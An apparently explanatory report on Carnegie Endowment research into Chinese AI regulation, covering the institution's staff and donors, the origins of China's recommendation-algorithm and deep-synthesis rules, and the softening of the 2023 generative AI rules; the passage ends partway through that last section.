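# Carnegie Endowment research on China's AI regulation and international AI institutions

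## Who does Carnegie's AI research, and the background it assumes

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington, DC. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. More than 200 experts work for it, in Washington and in centers abroad, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate change. Since the early 2020s, a small group of them has studied how the Chinese government makes rules for artificial intelligence and which international bodies should assess and govern the technology.

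### Programs and people

Much of Carnegie's AI research comes from the Technology and International Affairs Program, which also covers cyber risk, biotechnology and the spread of information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* page divides the program's AI research into three areas: geopolitics and international security, development in poorer countries, and building institutions to govern AI. The Asia Program, also in Washington, came to the subject through regional politics. It reports in the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that it hired four technology scholars in the previous five years, including one for China.

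Carnegie's main authors on Chinese AI policy belong to its technology and Asia programs rather than to Carnegie China. The two programs share a joint project, the China AI Initiative, which has a team of ten. On the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page, the team describes its method as a mix of Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. It also convenes American and Chinese experts for talks. Carnegie China operated in Beijing for years, then moved its registration to Singapore and widened its scope to China's role in East Asia and the world. It runs dialogues with Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. Its director since December 2025, Damien Ma, works from Singapore, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025).

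Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow in the Asia Program, and Scott Singer, a fellow in the technology program, direct the initiative together. According to *About Matt*, Sheehan worked as a journalist in China from 2010 to 2016. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. Singer has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and organizes Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from two countries.

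Jon Bateman directs the technology program with Arthur Nelson and has also written on how to counter disinformation. Hadrien Pouget, who has since left, had a background in technical AI research and worked on the European Union's AI Act and on technical standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Hadrien Pouget* page. Anton Leicht previously worked in government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. He studies the political economy of AI and the "AI middle powers", roughly the countries that matter in AI but don't lead it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht* page.

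Several of these people have helped build the institutions they write about. Carnegie's *Scott Singer* page credits him as lead writer of a report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned, and as a writer of the second International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie also claims a part in "incubating and promoting" the first such assessment, which the British government led. This involvement gives them knowledge that an outsider would lack, but also a stake in those institutions looking worthwhile, which a reader should allow for when a Carnegie paper recommends more of them.

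Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became Carnegie's president in 2021 and wrote on AI himself. In January 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down in July. He went to Stanford University (Social Science Space, *'Tino' Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences*, 2026). His successor is Avril Haines, who was US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment in June, it gave September 28 as her first day and did not name an interim leader. Haines's career has been in law, intelligence and national security, and it is too early to tell whether AI will remain as prominent at Carnegie as it was under Cuéllar.

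### Who pays

Carnegie publishes its donors each year in bands, without exact sums. The list in its 2024 annual report covers cash that arrived between July 2023 and June 2024. These donors supported the technology program, some of them along with other parts of Carnegie:

| Amount | Technology program only | Technology program and other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million and above | | Ford Foundation |
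| $1 million to $1,999,999 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; Tides Foundation | David & Lucile Packard Foundation; William and Flora Hewlett Foundation |
| $550,000 to $999,999 | | Google |
| $250,000 to $549,999 | Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Tom Crowley; Princeton University (for work on the information environment) | |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | OpenAI; Omidyar Network; Klingenstein and Bole family fund | |
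| $25,000 to $99,999 | Global Affairs Canada; Royal United Services Institute | |

The bands cover each donor's whole gift, so they don't show how much of Ford's money, for example, went to technology or to AI. Elsewhere in the report, the Carnegie Endowment thanks two donors specifically for supporting its AI work: Tides and McGovern, which gave $1 million. It also names Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as the backer of a US-China dialogue on AI. That money, less than $100,000, went to the Asia Program.

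Google and OpenAI, which both build frontier models, help pay for a program that writes about how to regulate them. The chipmaker Nvidia gave a smaller sum to Carnegie's general corporate fund. These amounts are modest relative to the $49.9 million Carnegie spent on operations that year. OpenAI's gift was at most half a percent of that budget, and Google's at most two percent. Investment returns covered about a third of Carnegie's spending. The company gifts would be a larger share of the technology program's budget, but the report doesn't list that budget.

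Grant records give more precise information about the funding of Sheehan's research. In March 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a project he led on international AI governance, and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A second two-year award, of $443,732, followed in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025). Both dates fall outside the twelve months covered by the donor list above, so one year's list is a poor guide to who funded any given paper.

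Besides grants, Carnegie was connected to Open Philanthropy through Holden Karnofsky, who had helped build Open Philanthropy before moving to Carnegie. He explained the move in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, writing that Carnegie wanted to give AI risk more attention and that Cuéllar took the largest risks seriously. Karnofsky kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a time. When describing his role in its decisions, he also disclosed that he was married to the president of a major AI company.

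To guard against donor influence, Carnegie promises in *Support Carnegie* that donors get no prior approval of drafts, no say in who takes part in a project, and no influence over findings. It accepts government money only from liberal democracies, which rules out funding from Beijing. This written policy protects scholars' conclusions but does much less to limit donors' influence over which questions get a two-year project, and a funder worried about catastrophic AI will naturally pay for research on it. Sheehan's conclusions have not simply supported that worry, though. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) found that concern about safety was rising in Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition, which weakens the hope that shared danger will bring the two governments together.

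### No institutional positions

Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, and it prints a notice to that effect under its publications. A paper on its website carries only the authority of its authors and the evidence they offer. Two fellows in the same program can disagree about chip exports or about talks with China, so a sentence that begins "Carnegie argues" is nearly always a mistake. Nobody at Carnegie has to reconcile the papers with each other, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the papers are consistent.

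### Terms and agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does, so a rule for frontier models needs a way to determine which ones it currently covers.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up the first ones after a summit in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes mostly advise and test, and they do not license models. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both dropping "safety" from their names. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from February 2025, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) have studied it in detail.

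Carnegie's research refers often to several Chinese bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including what people may publish online, and has led the country's AI rulemaking. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission under Xi Jinping, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, so it tends to see AI as a source of growth, and its influence over AI policy rose after 2022. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has written ethics rules for it. It led much of the early national planning for AI but lost several of its functions in a 2023 government reorganization.

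The fourth, TC260, is a technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It may be the one that matters most to a company from day to day, because it sets the details of compliance. A regulation can require a provider to prevent harmful output, but TC260 decides what to test, how many questions to use, and what score counts as a pass. Bureaucracies like these form the last layer of Sheehan's "policy funnel", a four-layer model of how ideas turn into Chinese regulations.

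Carnegie's researchers face a translation problem throughout their work because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese readers can tell from context that *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. In English, the two words have become associated with separate debates about AI. Usually, "AI safety" refers to accidents or systems that escape human control, while "AI security" refers to threats from hackers, spies and hostile states. When a Chinese official calls for AI *anquan*, the phrase can cover either of these, as well as politically unwelcome content, which the CAC treats as a threat to public order. Translators have rendered the title of one TC260 document on generative AI both as basic "safety" requirements and as basic "security" requirements.

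Because *anquan* is ambiguous, counting how often it appears is not enough to tell what concerns Chinese policymakers. If it appeared twice as often in this year's Chinese policy documents on AI as in last year's, the increase might reflect new worry about loss of control, tighter censorship, or fear of American chip sanctions. To tell which, one has to look at what the documents require people to do.

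### Two ways of framing advanced AI

Carnegie's researchers are contributing to a debate between two rival framings of advanced AI. People who adopt the safety framing see it mainly as a source of risks that all countries share: accidents, misuse and loss of control. Those who adopt the geopolitical framing see it mainly as something states compete over, above all the United States and China.

Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so its staff can argue for different approaches to AI. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar (then Carnegie's president) and colleagues (2023) proposed that experts from around the world assess the risks together, with as little political involvement as possible. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a fellow in Carnegie's technology program who had advised the US commerce secretary on AI and export controls,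 wrote *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* for the website AI Frontiers. He argues that current export rules try to keep the chips China can buy a generation behind, when they should keep America's total computing power ahead.

The safety and geopolitical framings can lead people to opposite advice from the same fact. If a Chinese company releases a very capable model, someone using the safety framing sees another system that could fail or fall into the wrong hands, and so one more reason to talk to Beijing, while someone using the geopolitical framing sees a smaller American lead and a reason to tighten controls. The sharpest disagreement is over shared technical work. Teaching a rival how to test a model for dangerous abilities makes everyone safer if the main danger is an accident, but it may also help the rival build better models. How much it helps is partly an empirical question,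 and few people on either side have good numbers for it.

Most of the authors in the cases that follow accept something from each framing, and the cases will show where each of them stands. The main works, by date of publication, are these:

- July 2023: Sheehan, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*
- October 2023: Suleyman and colleagues, the IPAIS proposal
- February 2024: Sheehan, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*
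- March 2024: Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*
- July 2024: Bateman and colleagues, *Beyond Open vs. Closed*
- August 2024: Pouget and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*
- August 2024: Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*
- September 2024: Karnofsky, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*
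- June 2025: Singer and colleagues, the study of CnAISDA
- June 2025: *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a state report with Singer as lead writer
- July 2025: Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*
- 2026: Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

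## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, traced to their origins

In 2021 and 2022, China adopted two sets of binding rules on common uses of AI. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what a person sees in a news feed or shopping app. The other covers deepfakes and other AI-generated media. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the rules and proposes a model of the process behind them. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows individual provisions back to their sources. Sheehan's main claim is that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies supplied much of the content, and that Xi Jinping and the other top leaders did not dictate the rules, contrary to a common picture of Chinese politics.

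### What the rules require

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Draft published | August 27, 2021 | January 28, 2022 |
| Signed | December 31, 2021 | November 25, 2022 |
| In force | March 1, 2022 | January 10, 2023 |
| Signatories | CAC; industry and information technology ministry; public security ministry; market regulator | CAC; industry and information technology ministry; public security ministry |

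The 2021 rules apply to online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, though they never use the term "artificial intelligence". They also cover algorithms used for "dispatching", which brings in food delivery. Most of the duties concern content. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and set up ways for staff to intervene manually, so that front pages, trending topics and pop-ups show material that fits those values. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English text as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

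Users also gained some protection from companies. A service must let them turn recommendations off or choose ones not based on their personal characteristics, and let them delete the tags it has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests, the company must give that person an explanation. Companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, or design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending.

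The CAC issued the draft of the recommendation algorithm rules alone, and the other three agencies joined it for the final version. The draft, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version does not. New articles cover fake news, older users and monopolies. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for the article on monopolies, since it was then pursuing the big platforms for anticompetitive conduct. That is plausible, but the draft already forbade "improper competition" in a longer list of abuses, so the regulator would have expanded the idea rather than introduced it.

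Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the rules in English as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must verify users' real identities and review both user inputs and system outputs. If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. All output must carry a technical mark that doesn't interfere with its use. Output that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, also needs a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove the mark or the label. App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessments and filings. Later rules specify the labels in more detail.

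### Filing an algorithm

Both sets of rules rely on the algorithm registry, an online government database that Sheehan considers the rules' most consequential feature. Companies must register algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules do not define these phrases, and many companies were unsure at first whether they had to file. Early entries ranged from search filters to an app that recommends parenting tips.

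The regulation lists only basic information that a company must submit. The registry's user manual asks for more, as Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found when they examined its screenshots. Taken together, the regulation and the manual give this procedure:

1. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
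2. It lists each open-source or self-built dataset that it used for training, with the source of the data, and states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.
3. It uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF.
4. The CAC or its provincial office checks that the file is complete. Within 30 working days, it either issues a filing number and publishes the entry, or refuses and explains why.
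5. The provider displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry.
6. It reports any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Formally, officials in the fourth step check the paperwork and do not judge the algorithm. Regulators began to treat filings more like license applications only when chatbots and the 2023 generative AI rules arrived. Filing can still take a lot of work, since some companies have had to make more than five filings for one app, each for a different algorithm. The deep synthesis rules extended the duty to file to "technical supporters", the organizations that provide the technology behind someone else's service.

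The public sees very little of this. The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, and most were a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, described its trending list with what amounts to this formula:

trending score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's system could have guessed this. The CAC does not publish the list of datasets or the self-assessment, partly to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether the self-assessment is thorough or perfunctory. The registry does not appear to give the government access to companies' code, though some foreign observers had assumed it did. It is doubtful that officials could have done much with the code anyway. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report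 that Sheehan cites, representatives of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language when they discussed its algorithms with CAC staff.

### Reverse engineering and the policy funnel

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He splits a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one backward. He searches state media for the first uses of distinctive terms, compares drafts with final texts, reads the Chinese scholarship that journalists and officials drew on, and talks to policy advisers and company staff. The party signals its priorities through state newspapers, so a jump in mentions of a term is a rough sign of official interest.

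He sorts his findings into the four layers of his policy funnel. The first layer, "real-world roots", is the economic, social and technical conditions that create a problem and limit what officials can do about it. The second is Xi's worldview and party ideology, which determine whether something counts as a problem and what kind of problem it is. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. The fourth is the bureaucracy, where ministries and party bodies draft the text and bargain over it.

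Sheehan warns that real regulations often move back and forth between the layers, and that the order and weight of the layers vary from case to case. This makes the funnel hard to refute, because almost any history of a regulation would fit it. It works better as a list of places to look for a regulation's origins, and can be judged by whether looking there turns up things that a reader of official documents would have missed. It did so in the case of delivery workers.

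### Delivery workers, from the street to Article 20

Article 20 of the 2021 rules applies to companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers. They must protect those workers' rights to pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards. It is not obvious why an internet regulator that mainly oversees online content would write such a clause. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the clause's origins, and Sheehan's 2024 paper adds interviews with people who advised on the drafting.

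The real-world roots lie in the food delivery business. By 2020, about six million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 percent of the market. They competed on speed. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the time limit for a three-kilometer delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who were late lost pay, so they ran red lights and rode against traffic. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai's traffic police recorded a rider casualty roughly every two days. These figures come from an investigation in the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, translated into English by Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about China. Riders also went on strike more often. The monitoring group China Labor Bulletin counted ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019.

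The ideological layer affected whether anyone could publish criticism of this. The treatment of migrant workers conflicted with party doctrine and with "common prosperity", Xi's campaign to narrow the wealth gap. In late 2020, the government also began cracking down on the country's largest technology companies. It canceled the stock market listing of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, and later fined Meituan $530 million for antitrust violations. Sheehan and Du suggest that such grim reporting might have been too inflammatory to publish a few years earlier, when the government was still championing these companies.

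Sociologists had been studying delivery riders and their apps for years. Sun Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, began in 2017. She called the riders' traffic violations an "inverse algorithm", the only way they had to cope with delivery times they couldn't change. Chinese researchers also built on American work, including the anthropologist Nick Seaver's idea of "algorithms as culture". *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, used this scholarship in its investigation, published on September 8, 2020. The investigation got more than three million views on Weibo alone.

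In state media, Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) repeated the findings in English later that month, and a leading television anchor said the platforms should treat riders as people, not machines. The companies had already responded the day after the findings were first published. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of leeway, and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the problem onto customers.

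Officials soon took up the issue. In November 2020, the CAC published a post urging companies not to turn consumers into "prisoners to algorithms", wording that Chuang thought echoed *Renwu*. In July 2021, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better algorithms for assigning orders and setting pay. Later that month, the market regulator, the CAC and five other agencies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" for delivery times and adopt a "moderate" one.

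The clause on workers was already in the CAC's August draft, as Article 17. Sheehan discusses it alongside changes made between the draft and the final version, which can make it seem like a later addition. The December text added only the explicit mention of pay and rest to the clause. The clause was therefore written before the public could comment, during the stage of drafting that outsiders see least. At that stage, a CAC bureau writes the text with help from outside specialists, sometimes more than a hundred, and a few may draft passages themselves. The text then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and the relevant ministries before publication.

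Advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan in interviews that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it were the reason for the clause. This is the best evidence in either paper because it bears on why officials acted, not only on the order of events. But the advisers are anonymous, and they were not the officials who approved the text. The campaign against the platforms was also under way by then, so the article may have given officials an opportunity to do something they were already inclined to do.

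The riders' own organizations had no such influence, and police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterward the authorities arrested a prominent labor organizer. Sheehan and Du describe this as a standard official response to social problems, in which the government arrests organizers and makes policy to address their grievances. Article 20 fits that description because it requires companies to protect workers but gives workers no say in how.

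### Toutiao and the missing editor

The content duties have an older history. Sheehan searched state media for "algorithmic recommendation" and its variants and found about one article every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, mostly business stories that used the term in passing. Then the number rose, and many of the new articles were about risks. Several attacked ByteDance's Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") by name. The app used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader and had become the country's most popular news app.

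In 2016, Xi told official media that they must serve the party. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said in a magazine interview that Toutiao was a neutral platform. He thought it had no business teaching its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon replied in an editorial that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an era of algorithms.

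In September 2017, the newspaper's website ran articles against recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The complaints were vulgar content, readers shut in an "information cocoon", and harm to content creators. The last article asked the government to improve its regulations. Punishments came before new regulations. The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers that December, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one named after Xi's "new era" slogan. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used to share jokes. Zhang apologized publicly.

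Sheehan accepts that the vulgar content and deceptive medical advertisements on such apps were real, but he thinks the regulation arose because Toutiao had let an algorithm decide which stories to feature. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision. The later requirement for staff to intervene in trending lists makes sense as a repair, since it puts a person back in charge of the decision. Of all Sheehan's traces, this one shows official motives most clearly, because the party published its objections.

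### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

The search for "deep synthesis" gave a clearer result, since the term had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020. Until then, officials had worried about deepfakes. In February 2019, an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television series. The clip went viral, and two months later legislators proposed banning this kind of misuse of a person's likeness. After a second outcry that year, over a face-swapping app called Zao, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules requiring labels on faked audio and video.

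Tencent owns the super-app WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and successful online games, so it had a lot to gain from AI-generated media and some reason to fear a crackdown. In May 2020, its in-house research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific name for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged risks such as fraud and election interference, but advised governments not to rush. The party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it called for rules that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title.

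There is good evidence of where the term came from, but none of why officials chose it. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have found it already in use. Sheehan says that how it reached them remains a mystery. He also thinks the term's success may have worked against Tencent. To promote the technology, Tencent's report described many uses besides face-swapping, and the regulation covers that wider field, including AI-written text. Regulators might have made the rules that broad anyway. Because the rules were so broad, they technically applied to tools like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the Chinese agencies signed them.

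The idea for the algorithm registry may have come from any of several sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, while the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules, an expert pointed it to New York City's public list of the algorithms that city agencies use, which helps citizens check on their government. If officials borrowed from that list, they applied the idea to private companies instead. The Chinese government has also long registered things, from books to websites, and the CAC had created a registry for blockchains in 2019.

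### Did the rules come from the top?

In Sheehan's view, Xi sets the overall direction and can stop anything he dislikes, but he left the details of AI regulation to others. Sheehan bases this partly on state media, which often describe Xi as directing a policy when he takes a close interest in it but did not do so for these rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising approach that Sheehan associates with Xi's personal interventions.

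China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* gives Xi a much more central role than Sheehan does. It opens with a 2019 line from Xi that Sheehan's account doesn't include, "We must use mainstream values to steer algorithms". Wan Xinrong, who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, quotes the original Chinese in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*. Xi's phrase is *zhuliu jiazhi daoxiang*, or "mainstream value orientation", which Article 6 of the 2021 rules requires providers to uphold. The CAC had already told companies in 2019 to build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values, according to South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. So if one traces the most important content duty in the rules using Sheehan's own technique, Xi is part of its history.

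Xi's remark about algorithms, made at a Politburo session on the media in January 2019, may have summed up what the propaganda authorities already thought. The *People's Daily* had by then been making the same argument against Toutiao for two years. The official English report, Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated media development* (2019), includes his call to use AI in news work but omits the remark about algorithms.

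The Central Committee's five-year plan for legal work, issued in December 2020, is a bigger difficulty for the thesis because it listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the matters needing rules. Sheehan reads it as a victory for the CAC, which had claimed both topics and got them onto the party's agenda. The order of events supports him. In early 2019, the CAC had asked an industry alliance to study the two technologies. The alliance's committee then drafted an industry pledge, under which companies would leave users free to make their own choices and promote wholesome content online. The pledge resembles an early draft of the 2021 rules. But nobody outside the party has seen how the two items got onto the Central Committee's list, and once they were on it, the CAC had an instruction from above.

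Party bodies also kept up the pressure while the CAC was drafting. In early August 2021, about three weeks before the CAC published its text, the party's Publicity Department and other agencies called for "comprehensive governance" of algorithmic recommendations (Caixin Global, 2021). The next month, the CAC and eight other departments issued general guidance on algorithms that cites Xi's "important thinking" on China as a cyber superpower (DigiChina, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*). Chinese policy documents routinely open this way, so the citation is weak evidence of party pressure. The Publicity Department's involvement is stronger evidence, since it shows a central party organ pressing for the same kind of control in the month the CAC published its text.

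Sheehan's thesis is therefore strongest for the parts of the rules least related to content. Party leaders had no visible role in the clause on delivery workers, the term "deep synthesis" or the design of the registry. But he understates their influence on the content requirements when he writes that top leaders were not the key players. He does rank information control first among the motives for China's AI rules, and he calls the concern with content their backbone. The leadership set that priority, and the CAC exists to carry it out.

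Reverse engineering is also biased toward finding people who got their way, because it starts from provisions that became law. The August draft banned discriminatory user tags, but the ban was gone by December. Whoever had it removed also shaped the regulation, and identifying them might reveal as much about power in the process as the story of the delivery workers does.

### Can the party ignore its own rules?

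Sheehan argues that the rules matter because companies have to change their products to comply, and Chinese exports will carry those changes abroad. He also expects researchers to look for techniques that meet the requirements, and he thinks other governments can learn from tools such as the registry, whatever they think of the censorship. Some foreign analysts dismiss the rules because Xi and the party have unchecked power to disregard them. Sheehan grants that this argument has a basis in reality but disagrees that it makes the rules meaningless.

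The reply holds for companies, because a government that breaks its own laws when it likes can still make ByteDance obey them. The objection stands for a citizen with a grievance against the state. Sheehan himself acknowledges that the rules give people real protection from companies and none from the party-state. Wang (2026) emphasizes this gap in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, treating information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance and finding no commitment to free expression in the frameworks Beijing promotes abroad. Most of Wang's evidence concerns chatbots and diplomacy, so it doesn't contradict Sheehan's account of how the earlier rules came about, but it does suggest that an open drafting process can still serve a repressive purpose.

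It is hard to establish how strictly officials enforce the two sets of rules. Fines in the 2021 rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,500), and apply to breaches of duties such as filing and offering an off switch. Meituan's antitrust fine was about 34,000 times the maximum. The rules set no fine for violations of the workers' clause and instead refer officials to other applicable laws. The greatest threat to a company is losing access to its users, as Toutiao did in 2018, before either set of rules existed.

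The registry does operate, and large companies have filed, but filings may not get much scrutiny. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous author Bit Wise reported on interviews from spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide AI companies through the process. Bit Wise concluded that ordinary algorithm filing was fairly easy and largely a formality, and that officials kept their real testing for generative AI. The original complaint about news feeds has also persisted. The *People's Daily* complained of "information cocoons" in 2017, and Fortune (2024) reported that the CAC was again targeting echo chambers on social media in November 2024, more than two years after the recommendation rules took effect.

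Delivery companies responded. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. In its registry entry, Meituan states that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and shows the customer the longest. Ele.me states that it does not use the minimum time and that riders can ask for more time in difficult conditions. The companies wrote these descriptions themselves for the regulator. Sheehan did not set out to measure whether riders' lives improved, but he mentions anecdotal evidence that the work remains grueling and precarious. More than a year after the government's July 2021 guidance on platform work, Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* described companies that kept labor costs down by treating workers as independent contractors, while their algorithms grew better at controlling those workers.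 The Next Web reports that newer rules on gig work go further than Article 20 and require platforms to open their delivery algorithms to negotiation with workers' representatives.

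## The generative AI rules and the cycle of control and growth

China's deep synthesis rules technically covered ChatGPT, but the CAC soon judged them inadequate for chatbots. Labeling, which can warn viewers that a video is fake, does little about a chatbot's false or politically unwelcome answers. The rules also left out systems that run offline. On April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI. Sheehan noted that it covered almost exactly the same applications as the deep synthesis rules but addressed new concerns.

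The final version, published in July, was much milder. Singer and Sheehan later drew on this retreat for a general explanation of Chinese AI policy, in which the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically and economically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. This explanation is harder to support than the retreat itself, which is easy to document.

### From April to July

The April draft made providers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and required output to be "true and accurate". Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, much of it wrong or biased, and nobody knew how to stop the models from making things up. Taken literally, the draft banned every chatbot then in existence. The two texts differ most on these points:

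| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, as well as offering them to the public | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
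| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it cannot recur | Remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' real identities | Provider must collect them | No such clause |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines under the regulation itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service |

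Most of the softening replaced duties to achieve a result with duties to make an effort. Under the July wording, a provider does not break the rules merely because its chatbot gets a date wrong. The narrower scope also let companies train and test models internally without falling under the regulation. The deep synthesis rules still required providers to verify users' real identities, so dropping the clause on them changed less than it seems to.

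The political requirements changed little. Output still had to reflect "core socialist values", and providers were still responsible for it as if they had produced it themselves. The July text also added provisions that read like industrial policy, including support for domestic chips and shared computing power, and it gave development and security equal weight.

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) credit the changes to scholars and companies. Researchers held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot about a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in the title of an analysis she published just after the final text: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

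Sheehan's reverse engineering should work well for this episode, which has a draft, a final text and an unusually open argument in between. In his first paper, Sheehan announced a series of three, and in the second he reserved the debates over generative AI for "the third and final paper", which seems never to have appeared. The 2025 article covers the episode in two paragraphs, which name the groups that pushed back but do not trace any amendment to a particular person or company. The evidence for outside influence is therefore thinner here than for the clause on delivery workers, where Sheehan could draw on interviews.

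### What did the NDRC's signature mean?

The CAC issued the April draft alone, and six other agencies joined it in signing the July text. The NDRC was listed second, after the CAC. It had signed neither of the two earlier regulations, and Sheehan did not include it among the main agencies in AI regulation in a paper published that same month. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures in the Chinese bureaucracy is one measure of an agency's influence, which affects its budget and its officials' careers. They treat the NDRC's position as a sign that the economic planners had begun to challenge the CAC's dominance.

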